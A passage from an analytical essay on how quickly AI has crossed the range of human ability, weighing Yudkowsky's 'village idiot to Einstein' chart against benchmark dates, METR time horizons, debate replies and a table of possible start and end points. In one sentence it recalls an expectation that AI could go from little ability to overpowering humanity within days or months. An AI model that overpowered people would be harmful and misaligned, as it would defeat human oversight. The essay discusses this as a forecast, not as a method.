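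Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. He didn't say when that period began, but it is very close to the time from GPT-3 in May 2020 to the first gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025. Starting with GPT-3 conflicts with his other remark. If AI reached the lowest level with GPT-4o in May 2024, the olympiad score came only 14 months later, which is 1.6 percent of 75 years. Five and a quarter years from GPT-4o would end in August 2029.

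A percentage also makes a long delay look short. One participant in the debate said even if the crossing took another ten years and two theoretical breakthroughs, it would still look close to vertical on a chart. But ten years gives governments and researchers far more time to respond than ten days. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that AI ability would at some point increase rapidly, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A former colleague remembered him expecting AI to go from almost no intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

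Five years is much longer than Yudkowsky predicted, but his prediction was about AI that improves itself. People did most of the work of improving the models released from 2020 to 2025. The models' progress is therefore evidence against a very fast crossing under human direction, and weaker evidence about what would happen without human direction.

### Replies to the statement

Several people were puzzled that Yudkowsky had conceded anything, because they had understood his essay to be about the vast space above Einstein, and no result from current AI could show that space to be smaller. This is a fair defence of the essay, which gives no dates, but not of Yudkowsky's own expectations. He replied that he had indeed been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently "village idiot" to apparently Einstein.

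The suggestion that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with knowledge could also explain a slow crossing of the human range. Adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence would, so each step takes longer. On this view, that range might still be narrow for a system whose intelligence was increasing.

If that is right, AI should cross the human range faster on tests where stored knowledge helps little. Some results fit this prediction. AI went from near zero to above the average test taker in 14 months on ARC-AGI-2 and probably in about six months on ARC-AGI-3, while it took about three years or more to go from non-specialist to expert level on MMLU. But the ARC-AGI tests came out later than MMLU, when developers had more computing power and better methods, so the faster crossings could also reflect faster progress in general, or developers deliberately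 training models on similar puzzles.

A related reply is that the crossing was slow because language models learn by imitation. Developers train a model from scratch on human writing, and within months it goes from producing random text to something like human ability. Ordinary writing is plentiful, but there is far less writing by people like Einstein, so further progress depends on new research. If so, the rapid rise followed by slower improvement would come from this training method, and would not show that the human range is wide.

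But imitation can't be the general reason for slow crossings. Traditional chess programs searched through possible moves and used rules written by their designers, without learning from human games, and they still took about half a century to cross the human range.

Another participant doubted that progress had slowed at all. The clearest evidence against a slowdown is METR's time horizons. The 50% horizon doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three to four months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even the low end of METR's wide range for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about five months.

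The person who had blamed imitation objected that METR compares finished models, whereas he meant the rise in ability during the training of one model. Both can be right, because a model improves enormously during its first months of training, while successive models improve at a steadier pace. The pace between finished models matters more for dating thresholds, because people use and test finished models. That pace has not slowed, so the imitation argument doesn't explain the years between GPT-3 and the olympiad.

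The most radical reply is that current models are not on Yudkowsky's line. If they produce human-like answers by a different kind of process, their progress reveals little about how fast an AI with human-like general intelligence would go from "village idiot" to Einstein. The person who made this argument still expects the original chart to be roughly right once such an AI exists. The argument is consistent, but it means that no system built so far can test the chart, so anyone who accepts it can't cite the fast progress of current models as evidence for the chart.

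### Possible start and end dates

To calculate one duration for general-purpose systems, we need a date for each end of the range. Each of these starting dates has some support:

- **GPT-3 (May 2020)** scored higher than non-specialist crowdworkers on MMLU.
- **ChatGPT (November 2022)** could hold a conversation with anyone, but scored below people on several SuperGLUE tasks.
- **GPT-4 (March 2023)** roughly equalled the average person at choosing sensible continuations on HellaSwag, and passed a simulated bar exam.
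- **GPT-4o (May 2024)** and **o1 (September 2024)** are Yudkowsky's suggestions.
- **Not yet** is the answer if the threshold includes physical skills, lasting memory or a human-like kind of intelligence.

When GPT-4 was new, people in a forum discussion disagreed about how it compared with a "village idiot". One couldn't imagine anyone talking to both and deciding that the person was smarter. Another thought GPT-4 was far worse at most of what such a person uses a brain for, such as navigating a complicated place while controlling a body. Someone replied that this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees.

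It is at least as hard to date when AI reached the top of the range. An olympiad gold medal has a clear date, but it shows AI matching excellent students rather than the best mathematicians. The best human score on a research-level test would be a higher standard, but FrontierMath's hardest problems have no human comparison group. A possible substitute is Erdős problem 728, which AI solved in January 2026 with some human help. But it is only one problem, and it may have been unsolved because few people had tried it.

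A major independent discovery would come closest to what "Einstein" suggests, but experts would have to agree that the result was correct, important and the system's own work. There is no agreed date for such a discovery, so the last column gives the time from each start to November 2026. If the discovery is still to come, these times are minimums.

| Start | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | One research problem, January 2026 | Major independent discovery, no agreed date |
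|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 5 years 2 months | 5 years 8 months | 6 years 6 months so far |
| ChatGPT | 2 years 8 months | 3 years 2 months | 4 years so far |
| GPT-4 | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 8 months so far |
| GPT-4o | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 8 months | 2 years 6 months so far |
| o1 | 10 months | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 2 months so far |
| Not yet | Not yet measurable | Not yet measurable | Not yet measurable |

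AI crossed the human range in under a year if the crossing began with o1 and ended with olympiad gold. If it began with GPT-3 and ends only with a major discovery, it has already taken more than six years, or about 8.5 percent of the time since 1950, which is above Yudkowsky's 7 percent. Someone who thinks AI has yet to reach the lowest level can't give a duration.

Most of the figures in the table also use different abilities for the start and the end. The case for GPT-4o as the start is about general ability, whereas olympiad gold is about mathematics. AI Impacts avoided this by using the same task at both ends, but its series doesn't cover language models. Its list of the series, *Range of human performance*, was last changed in October 2022 and includes only particular games, diagnosing eye disease, and a page on human intelligence.

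MMLU allows a similar measurement for general-purpose systems because both human levels refer to the same questions. The crossing on MMLU took three to four and a half years. This duration is more meaningful than any in the table, but it applies only to academic knowledge and starts at the level of the average non-specialist. Measuring the whole crossing would require scores from the least able adults and the best experts on the same test.
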